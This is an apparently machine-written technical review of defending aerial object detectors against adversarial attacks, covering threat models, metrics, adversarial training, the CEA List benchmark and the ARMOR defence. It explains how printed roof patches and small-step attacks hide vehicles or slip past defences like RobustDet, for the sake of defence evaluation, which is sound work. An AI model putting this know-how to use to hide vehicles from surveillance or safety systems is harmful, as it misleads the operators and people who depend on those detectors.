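# Hardening aerial object detectors before deployment: adversarial training, certified robustness and adaptive testing

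## Aerial detectors, the attacks they face and how a defence is scored

An aerial object detector is a neural network that finds objects in images from drones, aircraft or satellites and draws a labelled box around each one. Operators use them for traffic counts, environmental monitoring and disaster relief, and engineers are studying them as a way to locate a runway during an aircraft's approach. A detector's output depends on its weights, millions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the network's boxes match the ones people drew on example images.

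An attacker can compute a change to an image that makes a detector's neural network miss an object in plain view. For an aerial detector, that change can be a pattern printed on a car roof. Hardening a detector means finding and reducing such weaknesses before deployment. Some teams retrain the network on manipulated images, and others put a filter in front of it that masks suspicious regions. These defences are usually empirical, meaning that the evidence for them comes from testing them against particular attacks. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given output beyond a stated bound. Formal verification checks whether a stated property holds for a given network on every input in a given set.

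### From image to boxes

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a detected box by six values: four coordinates, a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The detector takes an image and a confidence threshold and returns only the boxes whose confidence is above the threshold.

The network computes many more boxes before it produces that list. YOLOv3, an older member of the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family and the target of several aerial studies, divides the image into three grids, from coarse to fine, and proposes three boxes for each grid cell. Each proposal has an objectness score, which is the network's estimate of whether the box contains an object. An input of 416 by 416 pixels produces 10,647 proposals, most of them over empty ground. YOLO networks are one-stage detectors, which predict boxes and labels in a single pass. Two-stage detectors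 such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions, then classify and refine them.

The threshold removes low-scoring proposals, but duplicates remain because several neighbouring cells usually respond to the same car. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these duplicates. It usually measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. NMS keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this on the remaining boxes. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran their car detector with an objectness threshold of 0.5 and an NMS limit of 0.4. According to *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the detector of that name, both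 YOLO26 and the earlier YOLOv10 output one box per object without NMS.

An attacker can therefore hide an object by lowering its score, without erasing it from the network's computations. If a car's score falls from 0.9 to 0.45, the car is still among the raw proposals but is missing from the final list, which every downstream count, track or alert depends on.

### How a detector fails under attack

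In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024), Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by outcome. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object, and a fabrication attack makes it report objects that do not exist. Other attacks shift or shrink an object's bounding box, or change its label. Which failure matters most depends on how the detector is used. An attacker who wants to keep a vehicle out of a surveillance record needs a hiding attack. For an aircraft that takes its position from a detected runway, a misplaced box may be worse than no box, because the crew can notice a missing detection more easily than a slightly wrong one.

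Evaluators measure these failures with three counts. A detected box is a true positive if its label is right and its IoU with the hand-drawn box exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Any other detected box is a false positive, and an object without a correct box is a false negative. A hidden car adds one false negative, and a phantom car adds one false positive. A misplaced box can add one of each, because it counts as a false positive and leaves the real car unmatched.

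Nguyen and colleagues also list attacks on running time, which produce so many phantom boxes that NMS slows down. None of the accuracy scores below measures this slowdown, and a drone with a small processor has little spare computing power to handle it.

### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about an attacker, and a robustness figure holds only under those assumptions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers the transfer of attacks between models under a separate heading.

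The literature divides attacks into two traditions according to what the attacker can do. The first uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes δ spread over the whole image x. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises the detector's error L(f(x + δ), y), where f is the detector and y the correct answer, while keeping δ within a size limit ε. If ε is 8/255 and applies to each pixel separately, no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps, and a person will hardly notice the difference.

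An adversarial patch makes a large change to a small region of an image. Xiang and colleagues write the attacked image as x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ p, where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and the mask r is 1 outside the patch and 0 inside it. The attacker can choose any content p, but the threat model restricts the masks by limiting the number, size, shape and location of patches. Xiang and colleagues distinguish patches far from the object, close to it and over it, because an attacker who can reach the object can place patches that a bystander can't.

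For aerial systems, patches are a more realistic threat than digital attacks, which alter pixel values directly. Du and colleagues note that digital attacks presume full access to the image. An attacker with that access, between the camera and the detector, could erase the car from the image. An attacker on the ground can alter only part of the scene. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, give this as the reason physical attacks modify the object, since attackers can't change surroundings such as the sky. They also note that patches work only from certain viewpoints and fit badly on surfaces that are not flat. A car roof viewed from overhead largely avoids both problems.

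*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a study of a defence for aerial car detectors, adds that attackers can fix a patch to their own car at a safe distance from the camera, and that little blocks an overhead camera's view of the roof. Du and colleagues used printed patches and a drone to show that such attacks work in the physical world, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) examines the same question. The patch can also be placed beside the object, although for cars this suits only parked ones.

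The attacker on the ground is also at a disadvantage, because the patch must be ready before the aircraft takes the image and must work at angles, in light and in weather that nobody can fully predict. In the *ARMOR* threat model, the attacker must use one patch for all images and may not use the test images to compute it.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. Many papers classify attacks as white-box, grey-box or black-box, for full, partial or no knowledge of the target, but they define these categories differently. Whether the attacker knew about the defence is more useful for judging it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on another model, perhaps a public one, and hopes that it also works on the defended detector. An adaptive attack uses full knowledge of the defence, including the detector's retrained weights and any filter applied to its input.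 Wang and colleagues run both in *ARMOR*, using the transfer attack to measure practical risk and the adaptive attack, which they call defence-aware, as a stress test.

Du and colleagues name two cases in which an attacker can reasonably be assumed to have full knowledge of the detector: the operator took it from an open-source release, or the attacker obtained a copy and reverse-engineered it. Partial knowledge can also be enough. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* that their patches also worked on aerial detectors other than the one they were computed for. Testing a defence only against such transfer attacks, however, does not show how well it resists an attack designed to beat it.

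### What is different from the air

Most research on attacks and defences uses photographs taken at ground level, and its results do not automatically carry over to aerial images. The most obvious difference is that objects in aerial images are smaller. *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports mean object sizes of 156.6 pixels for PASCAL VOC and 99.5 pixels for COCO, two standard collections of everyday photographs. The mean is 55.3 pixels for the aerial collection DOTA and 12.8 for AI-TOD, which concentrates on tiny objects. Smaller objects are harder to detect, even without an attack. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that the detector Cascade R-CNN performs 50% worse on the drone images of VisDrone than on COCO and PASCAL VOC. A defence for aerial images therefore often starts with a weaker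 detector, which leaves less room for the defence to lower performance on unattacked images.

Small objects also distort the scoring, because an error of a few pixels lowers their IoU much more than it lowers that of large objects. If a box of 20 by 10 pixels is shifted 2 pixels right and 2 pixels down, it overlaps its original position by 18 × 8 = 144 pixels. The two boxes together cover 200 + 200 − 144 = 256 pixels, so the IoU is 144/256 = 0.56. A box of 200 by 100 pixels has an IoU of 0.94 after the same shift. Shifting the small box one more pixel in each direction lowers its IoU to 0.42, and an evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 then counts it as a miss and a false alarm. The large box can shift about 24 pixels in each direction before its IoU falls below 0.5. Some of the accuracy that an aerial detector loses under attack, or under a defence that blurs the image, may therefore come from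 boxes that are a pixel or two off around objects the detector still found.

The effect also applies to NMS. Two detections of the same 6-by-6-pixel object, offset by 2 pixels in each direction, have an IoU of only 0.29, so NMS with a threshold of 0.4 keeps both as separate objects.

Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, which treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve and computes the distance between the curves. For two boxes of equal size, it equals exp(−d/C), where d is the distance between their centres and C is a constant that they set to the mean object size in the data. With C = 12.8, the shift in the example gives 0.80 for both the small and the large box. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies people in infrared drone images, adopts this measure because IoU reacts too strongly to small pixel shifts. It notes, however, that the measure can be too lenient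 when the data also contain large objects.

Altitude and viewing angle change during a flight. For a camera pointing straight down, a climb from 60 to 100 metres shrinks a car to 60% of its length and 36% of its area in the image. *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), a benchmark with vertical and oblique images from several heights, documents how much the appearance of one class of object changes with altitude. *Generative Spatiotemporal Data Augmentation* (2025) lists shifts in altitude and angle among the main difficulties of drone images, along with small and densely packed objects. Altitude also limits attackers, because a printed pattern that covers only a handful of pixels cannot carry much detail. This is one reason attackers optimise aerial patches for smoothness.

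Wang and colleagues explain in *ARMOR* that footage is plentiful but labelled data are scarce, because every site has its own camera geometry, altitude and lighting, and someone has to draw the bounding boxes for each site by hand. Their main dataset, recorded by Du and colleagues, has 843 images of one side street, 780 for training and 63 for testing. CIFAR-10, used in much of the basic research on robustness, has 60,000 much smaller images. A site with so few labelled images cannot use training methods that need tens of thousands of examples. Results on 63 images of one street are also weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another.

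The last constraint is onboard computing power. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) recommends "nano" models for processing on the drone and larger ones for a ground station. According to the *ARMOR* paper, YOLOv11n has 3 million parameters and takes up 5 megabytes, while YOLOv3 has more than 60 million parameters and takes up 241 megabytes. Nguyen and colleagues cite a need for at least 10 frames per second in traffic monitoring, which leaves 100 milliseconds per frame. A defence that runs the detector 20 times in sequence on each frame must therefore finish each run in 5 milliseconds.

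Six collections of images recur in the research on aerial defences:

- VisDrone contains drone images of streets and public places, with boxes around people and vehicles. *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection with P2 Enhancement and Quantum-Inspired Lightweight Structure Search* (2026) finds a much larger share of very small objects in it than in AU-AIR, another drone dataset.
- DOTA consists of satellite and aircraft images with objects such as planes, ships, vehicles and sports fields, many of them in rotated boxes.
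- xView is a large set of satellite images with 60 classes of object at a resolution of about 30 centimetres per pixel, where a car is some 15 pixels long.
- COWC (Cars Overhead With Context) shows cars from above. Du and colleagues trained on a version with 25,384 colour images of 256 by 256 pixels.
- SeaDronesSee contains drone images of swimmers and boats on open water, for research on search and rescue.
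- LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) shows runways from an approaching aircraft, in a mixture of synthetic images and real landing footage.

### Scores, and what each one leaves out

Precision is the share of detected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Both depend on the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) removes this dependence. The evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) usually averages AP over the classes of object, but Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for an average over several IoU thresholds, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

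AP can stay high under a hiding attack even when every confidence score collapses, because it depends only on how the boxes are ranked. In *ARMOR*, a detector fine-tuned on the side street gave cars an average confidence of 0.96 on clean images and 0.14 under an adaptive patch attack, but its AP fell only from 1.00 to 0.95. With the common confidence threshold of 0.50, the detector would miss most of the cars under this attack.

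For this reason Wang and colleagues use average confidence over all real objects as their main measure. Du and colleagues use a related measure, the average share of the objectness score that the patch removes. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, counts as 0.67. Average confidence ignores false alarms, so AP is needed as well. One intermediate version of the *ARMOR* defence kept an average confidence of 0.59 under adaptive attack, but its AP was 0.30 because it also reported cars where there were none.

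Attack success rate, or fooling ratio, is the share of attacks that reached their goal, so it depends on how the goal is defined. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack study that counts a success only when every box in the image disappears. Another team might count each hidden object. The same attack on the same detector can then score low in one paper and high in another, especially in aerial images, which may contain dozens of vehicles.

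Certified recall applies to defences that come with a proof. Xiang and colleagues define it as the fraction of real objects for which a procedure can prove that no attack within the threat model can hide them. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier certified defence, describes this as a strict measure because an object counts only if no patch at any permitted location can hide it by any strategy. It also reports higher certified recall for classes with larger objects, so certified recall may be lower in aerial images, where objects are often small.

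Xiang and colleagues define "detected" more loosely, though, requiring only that a correctly labelled box cover a set fraction of the object's area. A box that contains the whole car but has three times its area passes whatever the fraction, with an IoU of 0.33.

Recall under the attacks tested is an upper bound on recall under the best possible attack, since a better attack may exist. Certified recall, which is proved, is a lower bound. The true value lies between the two if both figures use the same threat model and the same definition of a detection.

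### Bad weather and deliberate attack

Clouds, blur and sensor noise also make detectors fail, and papers often call resistance to them "robustness" too. Research teams measure it by adding artificial damage to clean images. In *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection*, Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues (2024) applied seven kinds of corruption at four severity levels to images of aircraft taken from other aircraft, and tested eight detectors. AP fell by an average of 22.7 points, though this figure is approximate because their breakdown by type of corruption averages nearer to 21. Fog and rain did little harm, but sensor noise did a lot. YOLOv8 scored 56.4 on clean images, 56.2 in fog and 18.3 under the noise a camera produces at high light sensitivity. For views of the ground, *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial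 Images* (2023) introduces two benchmarks based on DOTA, one of which adds clouds taken from real satellite images.

These benchmarks average over conditions that arise independently of the detector, whereas an attacker searches for the worst case and searches again when the defender changes something. *ARMOR* separates the effect of covering part of a car from the effect of an adversarial pattern, using drone images of car parks. The fine-tuned detector had an average confidence of 0.94 on clean images and 0.93 with a patch of random pixels on the car, so covering part of the roof made almost no difference. A transfer patch lowered confidence to 0.55 and an adaptive patch lowered it to 0.43. Without the random patch as a control, a reader could not tell how much of the drop came from the pattern.

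Making a detector robust to image corruption protects it only modestly against attack. When Wang and colleagues added simulated weather to the side-street training images, confidence rose from 0.18 to 0.36 under the transfer attack, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 under the adaptive attack. The architectures that best resist corruption may also differ from those that best resist attack. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding that two-stage detectors are harder to attack than one-stage detectors, but in corruption tests by Arsenos and colleagues, the YOLO models held up better than Faster R-CNN and the other multi-stage designs. The two findings come from different data and detectors, so they do not settle which design is safer, but a detector's good performance in fog is not evidence that it resists patch attacks.

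### What the defender can settle before a flight

Before take-off, the defender can change the model's weights through training, including adversarial training, which uses examples altered to maximise the model's error. The defender can also add preprocessing that masks, compresses or repaints parts of the image before the detector receives it.

The defender also chooses the confidence and NMS thresholds. Lowering the confidence threshold is the easiest countermeasure to a hiding attack, and the side-street figures, with confidence at 0.14 and AP at 0.95, suggest that it would let the detector recover many of the hidden cars. It would also cause more false alarms when there is no attack, and an attacker who knows the new threshold can try to push confidence below it.

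Finally, the operator can limit the system to certain altitudes, camera angles and weather, or to tasks in which a person checks the output. Such limits also keep the test results relevant, since tests at 60 metres with the camera pointing straight down do not show how the detector performs at 100 metres with an oblique view.

The defender chooses all these settings before seeing the attacker's patch. Xiang and colleagues designed their defence for this situation, with one fixed set of parameters for patches of any shape, size or location. The certificate is calculated separately and does require a stated patch size and set of locations, because nobody can prove anything about an attacker without limits. Whoever approves the system has to decide whether those limits match what someone could put on a roof where the system will fly.

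## Adversarial training experiments on general image sets

Adversarial training, the most common empirical defence for detectors, trains the network on attacked images. Most of the experiments use everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC and COCO. The method comes from work on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image.

### One training step

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write the objective of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

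min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's weights and E for the average over the training images x with their correct answers y. The constraint ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε is the per-pixel limit from the threat model. The inner maximum is the largest error that an allowed change δ can cause on an image. The outer minimization finds the weights that make this worst-case error smallest on average. Ordinary training does the same minimization with δ fixed at zero.

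Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this use climbs towards a higher loss despite its name. One training step then runs as follows:

1. The program picks a random starting δ within the limit.
2. It runs the detector on x + δ and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the error.
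3. It moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the harmful direction and cuts back any value that has left the permitted range. As a formula, δ becomes clip(δ + α · sign(∇L)).
4. It repeats the second and third operations a set number of times.
5. It computes the loss on the final attacked image and changes the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value of 120 can rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128. It then stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign.

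This search slows training. Each inner step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. With ten inner steps, training needs eleven forward and backward passes per weight update, ten for the search and one for the update itself, while ordinary training needs one. A one-day training run would therefore take about eleven days.

Several teams have tried to reduce the computation that adversarial training requires. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) replaces the inner search with a single large step from a random starting point, and describes this as equally effective. Li and colleagues use FreeAT, which reuses gradients from one pass to the next. They report that it made detectors about as robust as full PGD training did, which took 20 times as long.

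### Conflicting gradients in the detection loss

A detector's loss, unlike a classifier's, has at least two parts, one for the class label and one for the position of the box. YOLO detectors add a third for objectness. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, studied how the classification and localisation parts interact in SSD, a one-stage detector. Both parts depend on the same underlying network, so an attack on either one damaged both labels and boxes. The gradients of the two parts differed in size and often in direction. If raising a pixel value increases the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the localisation loss by 2, an attack on the sum raises the value because the total still increases by 1, even though the box becomes more accurate. An attack on the summed loss can therefore be weaker than an attack on one part, which gives the detector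 weaker examples to train on.

Zhang and Wang attacked the classification and localisation losses separately rather than attacking their sum. For each image, their program took one attack step on each loss, then trained on whichever of the two attacked images had the higher total loss. This needs three gradient computations per update, far fewer than ten-step PGD.

On PASCAL VOC, with ε = 8, their method raised mAP under an attack on the classification loss from 1.5 to 29.1, and under an attack on the localisation loss from 0.0 to 31.9. Training against the summed loss raised these figures to only 18.3 and 27.2. Their method also lowered clean mAP from 72.1 to 48.0. On COCO, clean mAP fell from 39.8 to 27.8, while mAP under another published attack rose from 2.8 to 16.5.

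Zhang and Wang's method did not outperform the summed loss in a later test. Li and colleagues retrained SSD with both methods and attacked it with 20 small PGD steps. Under the classification attack, Zhang and Wang's method scored 19.6 and the summed loss 20.7, with clean scores of 55.3 and 54.8. The set-ups differ, since Zhang and Wang trained from scratch and Li and colleagues started from a detector already trained on clean images. The gradients may well conflict, but the evidence that Zhang and Wang's method helps is weak.

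The choice of which parts of the loss to attack during training still matters. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* warns that robustness gained on one part can reduce robustness on another, and its method attacks objectness as well as labels and boxes. Leaving out objectness when training an aerial YOLO detector would create a serious gap, because hiding attacks can target objectness.

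### RobustDet and the cost in clean performance

In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, Dong, Wei and Lin (2022) investigated why hardened detectors do so much worse on clean images. When they trained an adversarially trained detector a little further on clean images, its loss rose on most attacked images. Training on attacked images raised the loss on clean ones even more. They concluded that learning from the two kinds of image requires conflicting changes to the same weights.

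RobustDet gives the detector several sets of filters. A small additional network, the discriminator, estimates whether an image is clean or attacked, and its output determines how the detector blends the filters. In the paper's own tests on PASCAL VOC, clean mAP fell from 77.5 to 75.4, while mAP under the classification attack rose from 1.8 to 41.5. On COCO, clean mAP fell from 42.0 to 36.7 and attacked mAP rose from 0.4 to 20.6. No earlier method had come close to this combination of clean and attacked mAP.

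Li and colleagues then attacked the published RobustDet model with the same limit of ε = 8. It scored 0.7 under the classification attack, compared with 1.3 for an undefended SSD. They had changed only the step size, from as much as ε in earlier evaluations to ε/4. A step of ε moves a pixel value across half its permitted range. According to their analysis, the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, and several small updates got past it. RobustDet's good clean score was real, but its robustness depended on this discriminator, so adaptive attacks are especially important for evaluating this kind of defence.

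Without RobustDet, the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy remains. The survey *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024) calls balancing the two a central theme of adversarial training for detectors. In *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) used attacked images to add variety during fine-tuning, and gained 1.1 points of clean mAP on COCO and 3.8 points under natural distortions such as blur and noise. They aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary and naturally degraded images, so these figures do not show that a detector can resist a strong attack without losing accuracy.

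### Starting from a robust backbone

Much of a detector's network is its backbone, which turns the image into features that later layers use to predict boxes and labels. Developers rarely train the backbone from scratch. They take one already trained to classify a large collection of photographs, usually ImageNet, and fine-tune it for detection. Li and colleagues started from backbones that had already been adversarially trained on ImageNet, whereas earlier work on robust detectors introduced attacks only during fine-tuning.

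They reasoned that adversarial training needs a lot of data and that detection sets are small. Their PASCAL VOC training set has 16,551 images. With an ordinary backbone, adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 58.5 on clean images and 19.0 under the classification attack. With the robust backbone and adjusted training settings, it scored 69.7 and 32.2. The same detector without any defence scored 80.4 on clean images and 0.1 under attack, so the robust backbone and new settings halved the loss of clean performance while also improving robustness.

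The training settings account for much of this gain. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the robust backbone with the same optimiser and learning rate as the rest of the detector, the scores fell to 54.2 and 21.2, hardly better than with an ordinary backbone. Fine-tuning at that rate apparently overwrites what the backbone has learned. The better figures came from setting the backbone's learning rate to one tenth of that, and freezing the backbone altogether gave 64.5 and 30.0.

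The choice of backbone also mattered more than the type of detector. On COCO, with ε = 4, three very different detectors with the same robust backbone scored between 25.2 and 27.7 under the classification attack. Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN with a more modern one of similar size raised its score under this attack from 25.5 to 32.4, and its clean score from 49.3 to 55.4. Attacks transferred more easily between detectors that shared a backbone. If an operator builds on a popular public backbone, an outside attacker can therefore develop attacks on a substitute detector with the same backbone, even if the rest of the operator's detector stays secret.

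### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training that goes on too long can lead to robust overfitting, in which the error on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on new attacked images starts to rise. Clean performance may still be improving at that point, so a developer who watches only the clean score will miss the problem. The usual precaution is to attack a separate set of validation images at intervals and keep the weights that perform best on them. This adds computation, because every check needs its own PGD search.

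Li and colleagues' results fit this pattern, though the effect is small. When they doubled the training time of their best Faster R-CNN, its score on clean images rose from 69.7 to 70.1, while its score fell from 32.2 to 31.2 under the classification attack and by 1.0 and 1.2 points under their two other attacks. With an ordinary backbone, longer training slightly improved robustness, so the best stopping point seems to depend on the backbone used at the start of training.

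A small training set should make robust overfitting worse, since the detector can fit its few examples more closely. For aerial images, Wang and colleagues report that ARMOR reduces this overfitting when labelled images are scarce.

### The CEA List benchmark

The broadest recent comparison comes from the French research institute CEA List. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, tested four attacks on seven detectors under the same conditions. All the detectors had learned from COCO, and the test images came from PASCAL VOC 2007. The attacks have different aims:

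- CAA changes labels, using the fact that some objects usually appear together.
- EBAD also changes labels. It combines several known detectors and refines the attack by querying a victim detector.
- OSFD distorts the features inside the network and has no single intended outcome. Objects may vanish, appear or change class.
- PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation to every image to create phantom objects.

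Winter and colleagues use two scores in addition to mAP. The first, AP_loc, treats all classes as one, so it measures whether the detector finds objects, regardless of how it labels them. The second, the classification success ratio (CSR), is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. The attacks affected the two scores differently. EBAD, computed on YOLOv3, lowered that detector's CSR by 51.0% but its AP_loc by only 19.5%, while OSFD lowered CSR by 70.2% and AP_loc by 93.5%. CSR does not measure labelling alone, however, because missed objects also lower it.

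They also measured how visibly each attack distorts images and how long it takes to compute. For visibility they used LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares a separate neural network's responses to the original and altered images. By the team's informal judgement, changes were hard to see below about 0.2 and visible above 0.3. The usual limit on single pixel changes was a poor guide to visibility. OSFD had the smallest maximum change, 7 steps out of 255, but its LPIPS distance was 0.20 when they computed the attack on YOLOv3. EBAD with a maximum change of 10 had a distance of 0.11. The symbol ε also varies in meaning, limiting the total change in EBAD but only the change at each step in CAA. Computing times on one graphics card were 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA.

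#### Weak transfer to one transformer detector

OSFD, computed on YOLOv3, lowered mAP by 84% to 93% on six of the seven detectors. It lowered the mAP of the seventh, DINO, by only 27.3%, from 89.6 to about 65. The three other attacks each lowered DINO's mAP by less than 5%. DINO is built from transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another, while older detectors rely on convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors.

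That conclusion rests almost entirely on DINO. DETR also predicts boxes with a transformer, on top of a convolutional backbone, but OSFD lowered its mAP by 89.5%. Mask R-CNN, tested with a transformer backbone, lost 85.5%. DINO's largest loss, 40.2%, came from the version of OSFD computed on this Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is related to DINO's but smaller. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer best between similar backbones. The benchmark included no attacks computed on DINO itself, so its good scores show resistance only to transfer attacks.

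Attacks can also fail to transfer for trivial reasons. An older attack called TOG reduced the mAP of the YOLOv3 implementation it was computed on to 1.9, but another implementation of YOLOv3 still scored 59.5. A defender who tested only the second implementation would have badly underestimated the danger.

#### Training on one attack or several

Winter and colleagues computed attacked images in advance, instead of searching for new attacks at every training step, and fine-tuned YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on them. Fine-tuning this way takes no more computation than ordinary training, but the attacks do not change as the detector improves. At the speed they report for OSFD, preparing the 780 training images of the side-street set would take about nine and a half hours.

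The table shows the mAP of YOLOv3 after fine-tuning on different sets. OSFD here is the version computed on YOLOv3.

| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA (ε = 30) | EBAD (ε = 50) | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA (ε = 30) | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD (ε = 50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
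| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on EBAD alone works slightly better than the mixed set against EBAD, and training on PhantomSponges works clearly better against PhantomSponges, but the mixed set gives the best worst case. The detector trained on it never scores below 64.8 under attack, while every detector trained on a single attack falls to 53.5 or lower against at least one attack. Winter and colleagues attribute this advantage to the different aims of OSFD, which mainly disrupts localisation, and EBAD, which mainly disrupts labels. The same effect appears with Faster R-CNN, whose lowest score was 62.1 after training on the mix, 51.5 after OSFD alone and 33.3 after EBAD alone.

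These figures support a warning in *LipSSD* (2026) that adversarial training for detectors usually depends on a particular attack objective, size limit and loss, and may transfer poorly to unseen attacks. Training on strong attacks transferred better than training on weak ones, but never completely.

Winter and colleagues also tried adding clean images to the training set, but recommend using only attacked images. The benefit of doing so depends on which attack generates the training images. When they cut the share of CAA images from 100% to 25%, YOLOv3's score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0, while its score on clean images rose by only 2 points. With OSFD images, the same cut lowered the score against OSFD only from 69.1 to 64.1. A developer without the computing power to attack every image would therefore lose much less robustness by training with OSFD than with CAA.

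Some hardened detectors scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones. YOLOv3 trained on OSFD, for example, had an mAP of 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 under the weaker version of CAA. An attack recomputed on the hardened weights should not improve the score, so the test images probably carried attacks computed on the original detectors. Winter and colleagues do not report recomputing them. The hardened scores are therefore best read as results against a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker with access to the hardened weights could probably lower them.

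### Small objects seen from above

The benchmark leaves out the attacks that matter most for aerial detectors. It excludes patches because they are measured by size and shape, which does not fit the distortion measures used for the other attacks. It excludes physical attacks because lighting and camera angles are hard to standardise. It also has no attack designed purely to hide objects, since the team found no recent one with available code. *IPG* (2025) does train on patches, but it attaches them at random to COCO's ground-level photographs rather than to aerial images. It reports better resistance both to its own patches and to ordinary occlusion.

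Object size is a further problem. Zhang and Wang list images with small objects among the failures of their hardened detector. Li and colleagues give separate COCO scores by size, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. For Faster R-CNN with the robust backbone, they are:

| Object size | Undefended, clean | Hardened, clean | Hardened, classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 |
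| Large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 |

Hardening reduced the clean score by 38% for small objects and 23% for large ones. Under attack, the hardened detector scored less than a quarter of the undefended detector's clean score on small objects, compared with 42% on large ones. The other two detectors in the comparison also lost proportionally more on small objects. Box errors of a few pixels may explain part of this, since they lower IoU more for small objects. But when Li and colleagues sorted the errors for objects of all sizes, they found that the attacks mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background.

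COCO's small class includes everything below 32 by 32 pixels, so the average score for that class is weak evidence of how a detector performs on objects as tiny as those in AI-TOD. Small objects in COCO are also often distant objects in scenes viewed from the side, whereas a car in a drone image appears as a roof among dozens of similar roofs. Nguyen and colleagues identify defences for small-object detection as a research gap.

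The robust backbone is the most promising result for sites with few labelled images, because most of the compute-intensive adversarial training has already been done elsewhere. But Li and colleagues used backbones trained on ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned them on sets of at least 16,551 images. It is therefore unclear whether the same features stay robust on car roofs, and whether 780 images are enough to adapt them. Winter and colleagues likewise call it an open question whether robustness gained on a standard benchmark carries over to different weather, lighting or sensors.

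## Training experiments on aerial images

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at Georgia Tech and two institutions in Abu Dhabi published ARMOR, a defence meant for sites with only a few hundred labelled images. Its training program blacks out the background of each image and puts patches of random pixels on the cars, instead of using optimised attacks.

### Why ARMOR avoids optimised attacks

Wang and colleagues start from a theory about which weaknesses an attack exploits. In this theory, real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images and lie on a thin surface among them, called the data manifold. A change along the surface gives another realistic image, such as the same car in a different colour, while a change away from it gives an image that no camera would record, such as a street with faint computed noise across the asphalt. According to the theory, ordinary adversarial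 training mainly protects against unrealistic changes. A printed patch on a car roof is closer to a realistic change, because it alters the object itself.

On-manifold adversarial training, an existing method, therefore searches for harmful changes along the surface. It first models the surface, usually with a generative network, and then runs the min-max search on that model. Wang and colleagues estimate that the generative network alone needs about 10,000 training images, even when a developer adapts an existing network. They also regard adversarial training as unstable when images are scarce. ARMOR replaces both steps with operations that need only the bounding boxes people have already drawn for ordinary training.

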